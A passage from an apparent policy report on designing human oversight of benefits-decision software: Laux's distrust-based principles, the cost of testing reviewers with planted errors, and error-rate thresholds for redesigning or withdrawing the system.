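Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent, biased or self-interested. The idea, called institutionalised distrust, comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government more readily when courts and other checks would protect them from bad officials. In the EDPS's summary, Laux applies this to oversight through six principles:

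- Organisations justify in writing why they need the system and what they expect from it.
- Overseers and auditors serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation.
- Several people or bodies share important decisions.
- Each overseeing body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge failures of oversight in court.
- Organisations publish how oversight works and the results of tests on it.

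The last principle, publishing the results, would matter most in the benefits office. Applicants could learn, for example, that reviewers caught only five of 50 planted errors in files like theirs, and managers would find it harder to ignore a bad result.

Laux proposes design principles that can conflict with one another. An auditor who rotates out after two years is harder to influence but may have only just learned how the system fails. Sharing a decision among people with the same prejudice adds little protection. The proposal therefore needs measurement as well as institutions, since even an elaborate set of checks could fail without anyone noticing, just as a single reviewer could.

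### What the tests cost

Reviewing fifty planted files takes two and a half hours, though preparing them takes longer. A monthly sample of 1,000 decisions, at 15 minutes each, would use 250 of the office's 500 reviewer hours. The office could instead check 200 decisions a month, using 50 hours, and combine the results over several months. It would take longer to notice a new fault this way, so it should check a larger sample after any major software change.

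The tests and logs also burden reviewers by monitoring them. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Small tests cannot support such decisions. If 50 planted errors are divided among ten reviewers, each person sees five. At the airport, it took around 100 fake items per person to separate good screeners from weak ones even roughly. Where scores have consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard, which took an average of 214 items. The figures for benefits reviewers would differ, but each reviewer would clearly need more than five.

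Rewarding reviewers for catching planted errors would also encourage them to object more often, even if that meant objecting to correct decisions. The office should tell staff that it runs tests, report results for the team, and use individual results mainly for support and training. Managers would still need to act if the log showed that someone had approved every file without opening it.

### When to redesign or withdraw the system

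The office should decide before testing which results would make it change or stop the system. Langer and colleagues warn that organisations can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. Neither the ICO nor the EDPS sets a numerical limit. The following rules are one reasonable way to set one.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers spoil at least as many decisions as they correct, overall or for one group | Redesign the review |
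| After review, a group gets more wrong decisions than staff would make without the software | Stop using the software for that group |
| Errors cause serious harm before anyone can correct them | Suspend the software immediately |
| The redesigned arrangement fails the same test | Withdraw the software |

The office's three-minute reviews would fail the first rule for people with unusual records, because they raise the error rate for this group from 15% to 16.9%. To apply the second rule, the office needs to know how well staff do alone, which it can learn from the tests without the software. If staff got 8% of unusual applications wrong with 15 minutes for each, these applicants would be better off without the software, and deciding all 1,000 by hand would take 250 hours. The half-hour reviews assumed earlier would lower the error rate further, to 3.9%, but would use all 500 hours. The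 office could defend switching to either option for this group, but could not defend keeping the present arrangement.

Uncertain results should count against the system, because the office, not the applicants, chose to use it. Suppose the office will tolerate an error rate of at most 10% for unusual records. If it finds seven errors in a sample of 100, the true rate could be as high as 12%, so the system fails. If it finds 35 errors in a sample of 500, the upper limit is about 9%, so the system passes. This rule gives the office a reason to check more unusual cases. If uncertain results counted in the system's favor, the office would have a reason to keep samples small.

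Withdrawing the software is practical only if the office can decide claims another way. The ICO suggests a fallback, such as manual review, and an agreed period in which developers can fix the fault. The office needs staff who can still decide claims manually and a plan for urgent payments. Otherwise, it may keep faulty software running because stopping it would leave people without money. It also has to use its logs to find and reopen past decisions that the same fault may have affected, because switching off the software doesn't correct earlier refusals.
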